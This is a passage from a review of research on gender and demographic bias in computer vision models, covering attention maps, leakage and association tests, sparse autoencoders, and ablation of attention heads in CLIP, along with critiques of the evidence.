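Occlusion maps are also an imperfect standard. Selvaraju and colleagues compared GradCAM with them on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is low, though higher than for most of the other methods they tested. Some of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, because a photograph with a grey or black square in it looks unlike anything in the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, makes this criticism of all tests that remove or scramble parts of a picture. It cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outscored leading methods on such tests.

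Researchers have proposed many replacements for GradCAM's averaging. According to a review from August 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, no single way of weighting the features guarantees that a map is causally accurate, detailed, efficient to compute and usable with any model.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test these methods before using them on a real model, by training a similar network that must use a known cue and checking that the maps highlight it. Most of the planted-shortcut tests described here used animals, X-rays or simple shapes. For a classifier of hospital staff, a better test would use a network for which hairstyle is the only useful cue. If the maps did not highlight hair, the developer would have little reason to trust a reassuring map of the real classifier.

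### Whether relying on a gendered region is a harm

Even a perfectly accurate attention map would not show whether relying on a gendered region is harmful in itself. Burns and colleagues describe the correct tennis caption as "not acceptable" because the model did not base it on the person. A comparison with human judgment supports their view, since someone who assumes that a tennis player must be a man has stereotyped the player even if the guess is right.

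According to Katzman and colleagues, a representational harm comes from how a system depicts, labels or leaves out a group. People who see the tag "doctor" do not see which pixels produced it. If two taggers gave identical tags to every picture, they would depict people identically, whatever cues they used. Reliance on hairstyle is therefore better treated as evidence about the cause of a harm, and as a warning of future errors, than as a harm in itself. The warning is most useful when the test set has very few pictures in which the cue suggests the wrong tag, such as pictures of male nurses with short hair.

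A label can be harmful even when the model relies on the right region of the image. Burns and colleagues counted it as a success when a model based "man" or "woman" on the person rather than on an umbrella. But Katzman and colleagues object to inferring gender from appearance at all, because they think the label reifies gender regardless of which part of the image the model used. Using a gendered region is also not always suspicious, since a model that looks for beards has to use the chin.

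An auditor who suspects a cue can test it by editing the pictures, for example by changing the doctors' hairstyles. If the label rarely changes, either the map was wrong or the cue hardly matters. If it changes often, the number of changed labels gives an idea of how many people the problem could affect. A heatmap score cannot provide that number, so the 0.94 for lipstick does not show how many men in lipstick the model fails to recognise.

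## What learned features encode about social groups

Researchers have to examine a model's features to find out what it detected in the regions that an attention map highlights. Most studies first test whether the activations contain information about a social group. They nearly always do, but it is hard to determine what this implies.

### Encoding, use and harm

A model encodes gender if someone can infer a pictured person's gender from the model's activations more accurately than by guessing. It uses gender for a label if changing only the gender information in those activations changes the label's score. Whether this use harms anyone depends on whose labels change and how those changes affect them.

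Suppose a network summarises every photograph of hospital staff in two numbers. The first, $s$, is 1 if there is a stethoscope and 0 if there isn't. The second, $g$, is 1 if the person looks like a woman and 0 otherwise. The network tags someone "doctor" if the score

$$y = 2s + wg$$

is above 1. Anyone can read gender from $g$, so the network encodes it whatever the value of $w$. If $w = 0$, the network does not use gender for this tag. If $w = -0.1$, it does, but a woman with a stethoscope still scores 1.9 and every tag stays the same. If $w = -1.5$, her score drops to 0.5 and she loses the tag, while a man with a stethoscope keeps it. A researcher who measured only how well $g$ reveals gender would get the same result in all three cases.

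### Probes and leakage

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as gender, from another network's activations. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, trained one on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. It was 97% accurate at layer 4 of the model and 94.5% at layer 16. A model needs some information about faces, hair or clothes to describe people, so high probe accuracy is normal for a capable vision model and is not in itself a sign of bias.

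The same idea also works on a classifier's output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested how well a second network, which they call an attacker, could guess a person's gender without seeing the picture. For dataset leakage, the attacker $f$ sees only the correct labels $Y_i$ for each picture, such as the objects in it. Leakage is the share of people whose gender $g_i$ it guesses correctly:

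$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[f(Y_i) = g_i\right].$$

Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, is calculated the same way, but with the classifier's scores instead of the correct labels. The attackers' data had equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

A classifier's mistakes make its output a noisier clue to gender than the correct labels. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues randomly changed correct labels until they were as inaccurate as the classifier, then measured leakage again. They call the difference between model leakage and this adjusted dataset leakage bias amplification:

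$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a),$$

where $a$ is the level of accuracy. They measured it with F1, which combines how many of the right labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right.

The table shows results for classifiers trained to predict objects (COCO) or activities (imSitu), but not gender. In the balanced versions of these datasets, each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men.

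| Training pictures | Leakage from correct labels (%) | Leakage after adding errors (%) | Leakage from the model (%) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, all | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

Balancing the dataset made the correct labels almost useless for guessing gender, but the attacker could still guess it from the imSitu model's scores three times out of four. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled content in the images. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of women and men cooking, with unlabelled children in many of the pictures. A model could learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the model would then predict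 cooking too often for women.

The comparison is uneven because the attackers received the models' raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the correct labels. A model might score "tie" slightly higher for men than for women without applying the tag to either, and the attacker could use that difference even though users wouldn't see it. Some of the measured amplification may come from this extra detail. Leakage also isn't the same as stereotyping, because a tagger that correctly tags neckties reveals gender too.

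Still, leakage can detect things that other measures miss. The correction in *Men Also Like Shopping* nearly halved bias amplification on COCO by that paper's own measure, but model leakage stayed almost the same (73.20% before and 73.31% after).

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the features. They trained a critic to predict gender from one of the classifier's layers, and at the same time trained the classifier to recognise objects while making the critic fail. The classifier's training minimises

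$$\sum_i \left[L\big(p(X_i), Y_i\big) - \lambda L_c\big(c(h_i), g_i\big)\right],$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error on the labels, $L_c$ is the critic's error on gender, $h_i$ is the layer's activations for picture $X_i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the critic gets. This reduced amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by only 1.2 and 2.3 points.

Blacking out the people in COCO pictures was less effective and lowered F1 by 5 points. The attacker still predicted gender correctly 65.7% of the time, so much of the information must have come from the surroundings or the outlines of the blacked-out figures.

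The small loss of accuracy suggests that the classifiers needed little gender-related information to label images. It does not show which labels had depended on gender, because retraining with a critic can change the whole network.

### Association tests on image vectors

Other researchers compare vectors directly, without an attacker. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted the implicit association test to image models. Their version uses the angles between the vectors a model gives to different pictures in place of people's sorting speeds.

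To test for an association between gender and careers, they collected 40 pictures each of men ($X$) and women ($Y$), and 21 pictures each for career ($A$) and family ($B$). For any picture of a person, $w$, they calculated how much closer it is to the career pictures than to the family pictures:

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The test statistic adds up these values for the men and subtracts the total for the women:

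$$s(X,Y,A,B) = \sum_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \sum_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B).$$

If gender made no difference, shuffling the men's and women's pictures into two new groups would often give a statistic as large. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger statistic. The effect size $d$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation across all the pictures of people. If men averaged 0.08, women averaged 0.02 and the standard deviation was 0.10, $d$ would be 0.6.

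Steed and Caliskan tested iGPT and SimCLRv2, two models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. Both associated men with careers and women with family, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74. iGPT also associated men with science and women with the liberal arts (0.44), but SimCLRv2 did not (−0.10). Both associated white people with tools and Black people with weapons, though that test used only six pictures of each group. When tested for an association between white people and pleasant things, the models showed an effect in the opposite direction, but it was not significant.

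They ran 15 such tests on each of two models and counted a result as significant if $p$ was below 0.1. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 30, and they found 13. Some of the associations are therefore probably real, but it is harder to say what each group is associated with. The word list for pleasant and unpleasant pictures included "rainbow" and "morgue". If the unpleasant pictures were darker on average, a test comparing light and dark skin could partly measure brightness.

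*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that a substantial share of the biases in early layers, including those about skin tone and weight, were connected to simple properties such as pixel brightness. Steed and Caliskan had tried to limit such confounds by choosing plain backgrounds and using family pictures with equal numbers of men and women. They caution that a positive result extends beyond the pictures tested only if those pictures represent the wider category well.

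Because the tests involve no labels or predictions, they measure only what the vectors encode. An occupation classifier trained on the same vectors might or might not rely on the association between men and careers.

### Splitting activations into named concepts

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things, so there is usually no one "gender number" to inspect. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for one recognisable concept. For activations $x$, it calculates

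$$z = \max\big(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where $z$ is the long list and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from it. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what it learns. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding $x$ accurately with few entries above zero.

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses an autoencoder to turn the 768 numbers CLIP produces for a picture into 6,144. During training, the autoencoder rebuilds the original 768 numbers several times, first from a few of the strongest of the 6,144 entries and then from twice as many each time. Training penalizes the errors from every attempt, so the strongest entries have to capture the broad content of the picture, and the weaker ones add detail.

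CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, which makes it easy to suggest names for the entries. Zaigrajew and colleagues matched each entry's direction with the nearest word in a vocabulary. They rejected a name if the match was weak or if the second-best word was more than half as similar as the best. One entry they left unnamed matched "hl", "hri" and "hig" about equally well. Only 140 entries received a valid name, so an entry that represents a stereotype could easily remain unnamed.

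A simple classifier trained on CLIP's vectors labelled CelebA faces as male or female. The "bearded" feature tended to be stronger in faces that the classifier labelled male, and "blonde" in faces it labelled female. "Glasses" was modestly associated with the male label.

To test whether the classifier used these concepts, Zaigrajew and colleagues strengthened each one in one picture of a woman and one of a man, converted the result back into a CLIP vector, and ran the classifier again. The probabilities moved in the expected directions. This is better evidence than a correlation that the classifier uses the concepts, but it comes from only two pictures, and strengthening a concept far enough produces vectors unlike those of any real photograph.

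### Switching features off

A larger experiment tested whether features for blond hair cause CLIP to misclassify gender. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found features that were more active for blond people, set them to zero, and had CLIP label new CelebA faces as male or female. At the two best layers, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.78% to 81.11%. Switching off CLIP's ordinary activations, chosen in the same way at the same layers, left it at 77.78%.

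CLIP was therefore using information linked to blond hair when it labelled people's gender, and this caused errors in the worst-served group. But the improvement is small. The reported accuracies for that group are consistent with a total of 180 pictures, which would make the gain six pictures. Joseph and colleagues also reported the best-performing autoencoder for each layer, which tends to make the gain look larger.

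Most features have less effect on their own. When Joseph and colleagues turned individual features up to their maximum, only 10% to 15% of those in CLIP's deeper layers clearly pushed its output towards one or a few concepts. Others may matter only in combination. A convincing name and matching pictures show what activates a feature, but not that CLIP uses it.

A comparison with random features can also change the interpretation of an apparently successful result. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, used sparse autoencoders to make the results of image searches more balanced. They looked for entries that were active in at least 90% of the pictures of one group but not in that many of any other group's. They switched off the strongest such entry for each group, rebuilt the vector, and blended it with the original:

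$$v' = \alpha\hat{v} + (1-\alpha)v.$$

The usual setting was $\alpha = 0.6$. Max Skew measures how far the mix of people in the search results departs from equal shares. For searches that used adjectives, altering CLIP's image vectors reduced Max Skew for gender from 21.9 to 14.2, and altering its text vectors reduced it to 7.1.

For image vectors, switching off the gender entries contributed little to the drop in gender skew. In a separate comparison, An and colleagues measured a skew of 13.9 after switching off the gender entries and 14.1 after switching off random ones. With the fully rebuilt vector ($\alpha = 1$), the figures were 10.5 and 10.6. Nearly all the improvement must therefore have come from passing the vectors through the autoencoder.

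The improvement may come partly from damage to the vectors during rebuilding, because a less accurate search returns a more random mix of people. With $\alpha = 1$, CLIP's accuracy on an easy test with ten categories fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. At the usual setting, accuracy was still 97.5%, so damage may not explain the whole improvement there.

The evidence for age and race is much better. With $\alpha = 1$, switching off the age entries gave an age skew of 72.7, compared with 90.1 for switching off random entries. The corresponding figures for race were 43.5 and 57.6. But some entries mix attributes. An and colleagues found that 40% of the age entries were skewed by gender, and that a "female" entry from an autoencoder trained on CelebA also represented hairstyle.

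### Guesses about people whose gender is hidden

If a picture doesn't show a person's gender, there is no correct answer, so accuracy can't be compared. Marin-Llobet and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate more than 800 such pictures, showing faceless or obscured people at work in 15 occupations. A human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then tested four fairly small open vision-language models.

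When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA mentioned it more often, and called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners male. The answers changed when the researchers asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows the results for nine of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | Qwen2-VL: guessed male (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: guessed male (%) | LLaVA: guessed male (%) | InternVL2.5: guessed male (%) |
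|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Cleaner | 86.4 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Make-up artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

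The models seem to treat "male" as the default. Occupational stereotypes cannot explain this pattern, because a model that followed them would guess that hairdressers and babysitters were women. When the researchers prompted Qwen2-VL to explain its guess about a florist, it generated an explanation that flower shops are typically associated with women but that the job is not gender-specific, and it guessed male.

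### The LALS score

To compare these guesses with what the models encode, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each one, which changes from layer to layer. The score for a picture at a given layer takes four steps:

1. Convert 21 female words, such as "woman" and "mother", and 21 male words into vectors with the model's own text encoder. Each female word counts as $+1$ and each male word as $-1$.
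2. Convert each patch's vector into the same space as the words, using an existing method called LatentLens.
3. Find the 20 words nearest to the patch, and average their values:

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k} g_i,$$

where $t$ is the patch, $\ell$ the layer, $k = 20$, $N_k$ the set of nearest words and $g_i$ the value of each word.

4. Average the scores of the 5% of patches that lean most strongly in either direction.

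If 14 of the 20 words nearest to a patch are female and 6 are male, the patch scores $(14-6)/20 = 0.4$. The score requires no labelled pictures and shows which parts of a picture are associated with gender.

In a test with kitchen scenes, adding a man produced male-leaning scores where he stood, and adding a woman produced female-leaning ones. Ten scenes without people had an average score of 0.001. Randomly swapping the words' gender labels shrank the signal by 98%.

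### Female associations, male answers

Marin-Llobet and colleagues sorted the occupations by the sign of their LALS in the middle layers and by the majority guess across the four models. Firefighters and construction workers were male on both measures, and nurses and make-up artists were female on both. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers were among the occupations that leaned female by LALS but received mostly male guesses. No occupation leaned male by LALS but received mostly female guesses.

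Sorting by majority exaggerates some of these differences. Averaged over the models, 53% of the guesses about preschool teachers were male, compared with 43% for nurses, yet the two occupations fall into different categories. The mismatch is much clearer for hairdressers.

The scores also changed across the network's layers. Male associations lasted to the final layer and often grew stronger. For nurses and make-up artists, the female association peaked about three quarters of the way through and then weakened. For the mismatched occupations, the female association started weaker and fell sharply near the end, sometimes becoming male. This decline was largest in InternVL2.5 and smallest in LLaVA, where female associations only shrank towards zero.

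Marin-Llobet and colleagues call this asymmetric filtering and suggest that it may explain the male guesses. But the late decline may not be the cause. These models produce their answer at a text position, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. A patch's contents in the last few layers have little opportunity to affect the answer, so the decline could come after the model has already used the information.

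### Pink scrubs and untuned models

Clothing colour had a large effect on the internal associations. The researchers changed only the colour of a construction worker's hat or a nurse's scrubs. A pink hat roughly halved the male association, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurse's female association compared with blue ones. So pictures with no visible gender can still contain cues that a model links with gender, and some of the differences between occupations may come from the colours Gemini chose. The test measured LALS, so it doesn't show whether pink clothes also changed the guesses.

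The researchers also compared Qwen2-VL with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Both versions had similar associations for each occupation, and the female associations weakened in the late layers of both, though less in the base version. This suggests that the pattern arises in the original training and that later tuning strengthens it. The evidence comes from one model, with 25 pictures per occupation.

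When Qwen2-VL received the name of an occupation such as "nurse" without a picture, the female association grew in the late layers. The decline therefore seems specific to how the model processes pictures.

### How strong the LALS evidence is

The word lists contain only male and female terms, so LALS cannot detect an association with non-binary people. A score near zero could mean that a patch has no link with gender or equal links with both lists. The scores also depend on the LatentLens conversion, which may be unreliable in early layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues did not test how much another method would change the results.

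Using 10 or 50 neighbouring words instead of 20 reportedly changed the results by less than 15%. But the main list has only 42 words, so 50 neighbours would include all of them and always give a score of zero, unless the database contains several vectors for each word.

The probe trained on people with visible gender offers an independent check on LALS. Its predictions for the ambiguous pictures correlated with LALS at 0.52, so the two measures shared about 27% of their variation. The researchers expected only moderate agreement because the probe had learned from obvious cues that these pictures lack. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open which measure better reflects what the model encodes.

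Two interventions test whether the models use the association. In the first, the researchers calculated a gender direction $d$ from the female and male words and removed it from every patch at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot d)\,d.$$

The share of nurses that the model guessed were female fell from 65% to 30%, and the share of preschool teachers fell from 60% to 40%. The share of firefighters stayed at 0%. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so these drops amount to seven pictures of nurses and four of preschool teachers.

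In the second experiment, they added a female direction, this time calculated from pictures of visibly female and male people. For three of the mismatched occupations, Qwen2-VL's rate of female guesses rose from about 22% to 100%, and LLaVA's reached about 97%. Adding a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the models can act on such a signal when it is strong enough. The removal experiment is more informative about what Qwen2-VL normally does, but it used fewer pictures per occupation and had no random comparison.

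Together, they are reasonable evidence that information in the middle layers affects the guess, but they do not identify which parts of the network, such as particular attention heads, weaken the female association later.

### Whether the guesses harm anyone

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the forced guess as a controlled test rather than a realistic use, and three of the four models did not mention gender when they were not required to guess it. They are more concerned about image search and hiring tools that use a model's internal vectors directly. In a preliminary test, they looked up the reference pictures whose vectors were closest to those of the ambiguous pictures. For florists and preschool teachers, about 70% to 80% of these reference pictures showed women, compared with almost none for construction workers. But the women in the reference pictures were in indoor service settings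 and the men were doing physical work outdoors, so the vectors may have matched on setting rather than gender.

When a picture doesn't show someone's gender, a neutral description is better than a guess, and most of these models already give one. Making the models' guesses match their internal associations would not help. A model that labelled every hairdresser whose face isn't visible a woman would be applying an occupational stereotype, while labelling them men treats men as the standard and leaves women out.

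## Tracing stereotyped errors to parts of the network

A model can encode gender without using it, so finding gender in one component of a network does not show that the component causes stereotyped errors. Intervening on the component gives stronger evidence. If researchers neutralise it, which is called ablation, and the model stops calling female doctors nurses, the model must have been using what that component contributed. As with switching off features, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of ablating random components.

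In the study of guesses about people whose gender is hidden, researchers altered whole layers of the network. Yasser and colleagues instead looked for the individual attention heads that lead CLIP to mislabel people's occupations.

### The photographs and their labels

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) describes a test set of 32,000 pictures of 50,000 people, with 52 labels such as "nurse" and "guitarist". Annotators recorded how they perceived each person's gender, age and skin tone. They also judged occupation by eye, and could give two labels to someone in scrubs who might be a doctor or a nurse. If annotators tended to assume that women in scrubs were nurses, the test would mark CLIP correct when it made the same mistake.

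Yasser and colleagues dropped ten of the 52 labels, including "patient" and "student", because these attracted too many wrong predictions. The list of labels can change the results. In their test, CLIP recognised 83.1% of female nurses and 44.9% of male nurses, a gap of 38.2 points. Gustafson and colleagues had found a gap of 12.9 points with all 52 labels, but they also used a smaller version of CLIP.

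### Splitting an image vector into head contributions

The version of CLIP that Yasser and colleagues studied cuts a picture into 256 patches and processes them in 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads (384 in all), which work in parallel and move information between parts of the image. Each layer also has a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately.

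Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final total becomes the image's vector. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write the vector for picture $x$ as a sum:

$$v(x) = v_0 + \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(x) + \sum_l m_l(x),$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value, $c_{l,h}(x)$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l(x)$ is that of the layer's MLP. CLIP's label scores depend on this vector, so a researcher can also calculate how much each head adds to the score for "nurse".

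Mean ablation replaces a head's contribution to each picture's representation with its average over all pictures, so the head adds the same amount whoever is in the photograph. When Gandelsman and colleagues did this to every MLP at once, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the direct contributions that mattered came from attention heads in the last four layers.

Mean ablation can correct one error and cause another. Suppose one head adds 0.5 to the "nurse" score, relative to "doctor", for every woman and subtracts 0.1 for every man. With equal numbers of women and men, its average contribution is 0.2. For a certain female doctor, the rest of the network contributes −0.3, so the total is 0.2 and CLIP picks "nurse". Ablation replaces the head's 0.5 with 0.2, so the total falls to −0.1 and CLIP picks "doctor". But a female nurse for whom the rest of the network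 also contributes −0.3 changes from "nurse" to "doctor" too.

### Choosing which heads to ablate

Yasser and colleagues chose their heads in four steps:

1. They wrote five short texts for each occupation and each gender, such as "Woman" and "Feminine face", and averaged the vectors for each set of five.
2. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all pictures of that occupation.
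3. They measured how close this average was to each text vector. A head became a candidate if it was clearly closer to one gender than to the others and also had some connection with the occupation.
4. They ablated the candidates together and measured the change in CLIP's predictions.

The third step alone cannot identify bias. If most of the nurses in the pictures are women, a head that accurately registers women will produce an average close to "woman" for nurses. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), a study of translation models, likewise treats highly ranked heads only as candidates until they have been tested by ablation.

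The procedure selected four heads for gender, two in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23. For comparison, the researchers ablated four random heads from the same layers and repeated this ten times.

### Doctors, nurses and craftsmen

Before ablation, women and men received significantly different labels in 19 of the 42 occupations. The table shows the results for 179 female and 180 male doctors.

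| Heads ablated | Cramér's V | Women labelled "doctor" (%) | Women labelled "nurse" (%) | Men labelled "doctor" (%) | Men labelled "nurse" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.399 | 13.4 | 78.2 | 37.2 | 39.4 |
| Layer 23, head 4 | 0.237 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| Layer 21, head 2 | 0.355 | 14.0 | 74.3 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Layer 21, head 10 | 0.356 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 37.8 | 38.9 |
| Layer 22, head 14 | 0.402 | 13.4 | 78.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
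| All four | 0.212 | 29.6 | 55.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |

Ablating all four heads reduced the number of female doctors labelled "nurse" by 41. The number labelled "doctor" rose by 29, and the remaining 12 received other wrong labels. Most of the change came from head 4 in layer 23, the last layer. CLIP still labelled more than half of the female doctors as nurses.

An ordinary comparison of the classifier's accuracy on male and female doctors would have detected both the problem and the improvement, but it would not have identified the head. The gap was 23.8 points before ablation and 8.7 points after.

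Across the occupations with significant differences, average V fell only from 0.381 to 0.362. With random heads, it stayed at 0.381 on average. Some of the remaining V is due to chance, since V tends to be too high in small samples. The four heads may therefore account for more than 5% of the real disparity, but clearly not for most of it.

Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, as expected from the example of the female nurse. If the loss was mainly on images of women, the gap between female and male nurses narrowed partly because accuracy on women fell. Of the 19 occupations, 11 gained accuracy, seven lost it and one stayed the same.

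The same trade-off appears among craftsmen, within a single occupation. CLIP labelled 38.6% of the women "seller", compared with 14.2% of the men. After ablation, the share it recognised correctly rose from 31.6% to 41.1% of the 158 women and fell from 41.5% to 38.6% of the 598 men. This narrowed the gap, but with 15 more women and 17 fewer men recognised, the total number of correct answers fell by two.

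Yasser and colleagues accept that ablation partly displaced the bias, and they offer it as a diagnosis rather than a remedy. I think they are right. CLIP had been using gender as a cue to predict occupations, correctly for some people and wrongly for others, and ablation weakened that cue for everyone.

### The same method fails for age

Only seven occupations had significant age differences. The largest was for guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but 44.8% of older ones. Ablating the three heads selected for age left recognition of older guards at 44.8% and raised V from 0.238 to 0.247. Across occupations, average V for age fell only from 0.224 to 0.222.

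Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but acknowledge that their ranking may instead work badly for age. The test was also weak because it included only 29 older guards.

Head 4 in layer 23 was selected for both age and gender. Ablating the age heads lowered V for gender by 0.015, almost as much as ablating the gender heads did (0.019). "Gender head" is therefore too simple a label for head 4, which seems to carry several kinds of information about people. Mean ablation removes all of them together.

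### Tuning and the random control

The third step of the selection needed two thresholds, one for closeness to a gender and one for connection with the occupation. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. They then reported V on the same photographs, so some of the improvement could come from choosing a combination that happened to suit those photographs.

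In the random control, V varied by only about 0.002 between sets of heads, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 0.019. But each random set was tried only once, while the selected heads came from a search for the best result. Choosing the thresholds on half the photographs and measuring V on the other half would have been a fairer test.

The rise in overall accuracy, from 64.30% to 64.72%, is weaker evidence that the heads were harmful. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that ablating a single head in a version of CLIP could improve image search by up to 1.2%, in an experiment unrelated to gender.

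The study also used Cramér's V to measure its success, although internal evidence is supposed to supplement metrics of this kind. Some reliance on output metrics is unavoidable, because a stereotyped error is an error in the model's output. But a fall in V would have looked just as good if the model had labeled the female doctors "sellers" instead. The separate rates for "doctor" and "nurse" showed that most of the changes were corrections.

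### Another study finds the same head

Yasser and colleagues present their work as the first attempt to find the components responsible for demographic bias in this kind of model, but Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) had already identified head 4 in layer 23 as the main gender head in a CLIP model of the same design. Their paper, *Debiasing CLIP*, used a different method and artificial pictures of women and men in 177 occupations.

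CLIP had to choose between the correct occupation and one associated with the other gender, such as "pilot" and "flight attendant". For the occupations with the largest gaps between women and men, Yeo and colleagues compared the heads that contributed most when CLIP was wrong with those that contributed most when it was right. They treated the heads that stood out in the wrong answers as candidates for ablation.

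They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested them on the other 152, which avoids much of the circularity in the later study. Ablating these heads reduced the average accuracy gap between women and men from 12.9 to 10.7 points. In the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the average fell from 54.7 to 43.7 points.

The accuracy gap measures stereotyping better here than in most audits because there are only two labels. Every wrong answer for a female pilot is "flight attendant", so a higher error rate for women always means more errors that fit the stereotype.

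Yeo and colleagues also tested a fuller method, which ablated the gender heads and strengthened others linked with occupations. It reduced the gap in the ten worst occupations to 18.0 points. Doing the same to random heads reduced that gap to 35.3 points but raised the average gap across all occupations to 14.6. The random changes may have reduced the gap in the ten occupations because these were chosen for their extreme gaps, and almost any change to the model will make extreme results less extreme. This suggests that not all of the fuller method's reduction came from finding the right heads.

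Text descriptions of the heads would not have singled out head 4 in layer 23 as the most important. Gandelsman and colleagues developed a method for picking the texts that best match the variation in a head's output. For head 2 in layer 21, the top two were "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", yet ablating this head barely changed how often CLIP recognised female doctors. For head 4 in layer 23, Yeo and colleagues list "Playful siblings" and "A photo of a young person" ahead of the texts about women and men. The reference to youth fits the head's apparent link with age.

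### Effects that ablation can miss

Ablation can underestimate a component's importance if other parts of the network compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in language models, where ablating one layer of attention heads made heads in a later layer more important. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that such compensation can also mislead researchers about what the ablated component did.

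The CLIP studies avoid this problem because they change only what a head adds directly to the final vector, which leaves the outputs of later layers unchanged. For the same reason, the method would miss a head in layer 10 that passes information about gender to heads in layer 23. The source of the stereotyped errors could therefore lie earlier in the network, with head 4 in layer 23 as the last step. The evidence that CLIP uses that head would still hold, but it would not explain how the association arises.

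### Masking the person in the picture

Causal mediation analysis can measure indirect effects as well. A researcher changes the input, then checks how much of the resulting change in output passes through a chosen component. Let $Y(i,j)$ be the output when the network receives input $i$ and the component behaves as it would for input $j$, with 0 for the original input and 1 for the changed one. Then

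$$\text{total effect} = Y(1,1)-Y(0,0), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = Y(0,1)-Y(0,0).$$

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied this to GLIP, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. For each type of object, they measured how much the rate of false detections differs between pictures of women and pictures of men, then added up these differences to get a bias score. GLIP tended to falsely detect furniture and pets more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men.

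On COCO, the score was 1.434 for 66 object types, or about 2 percentage points per type. Randomly splitting pictures of men into two groups gave 0.278, and splitting pictures of women gave 0.359, so chance cannot explain most of the difference. On the smaller PASCAL-Sentence dataset, the score was 0.763 and the random splits gave 0.341 and 0.381, so chance could account for a large part of that result.

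Masking the people in the COCO pictures reduced the score by 32.6%, while replacing gendered words in the prompt with "person" reduced it by 15.5%. To measure the indirect effect, Weng and colleagues gave GLIP the original pictures but set the attention heads in its image encoder to the values they take when the people are masked. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking.

The study concludes that the image encoder contributes most to the bias. However, masking a person hides their clothing, posture and anything they are holding, as well as their visible gender. Masking an equally large area elsewhere in the picture would have helped separate these effects.

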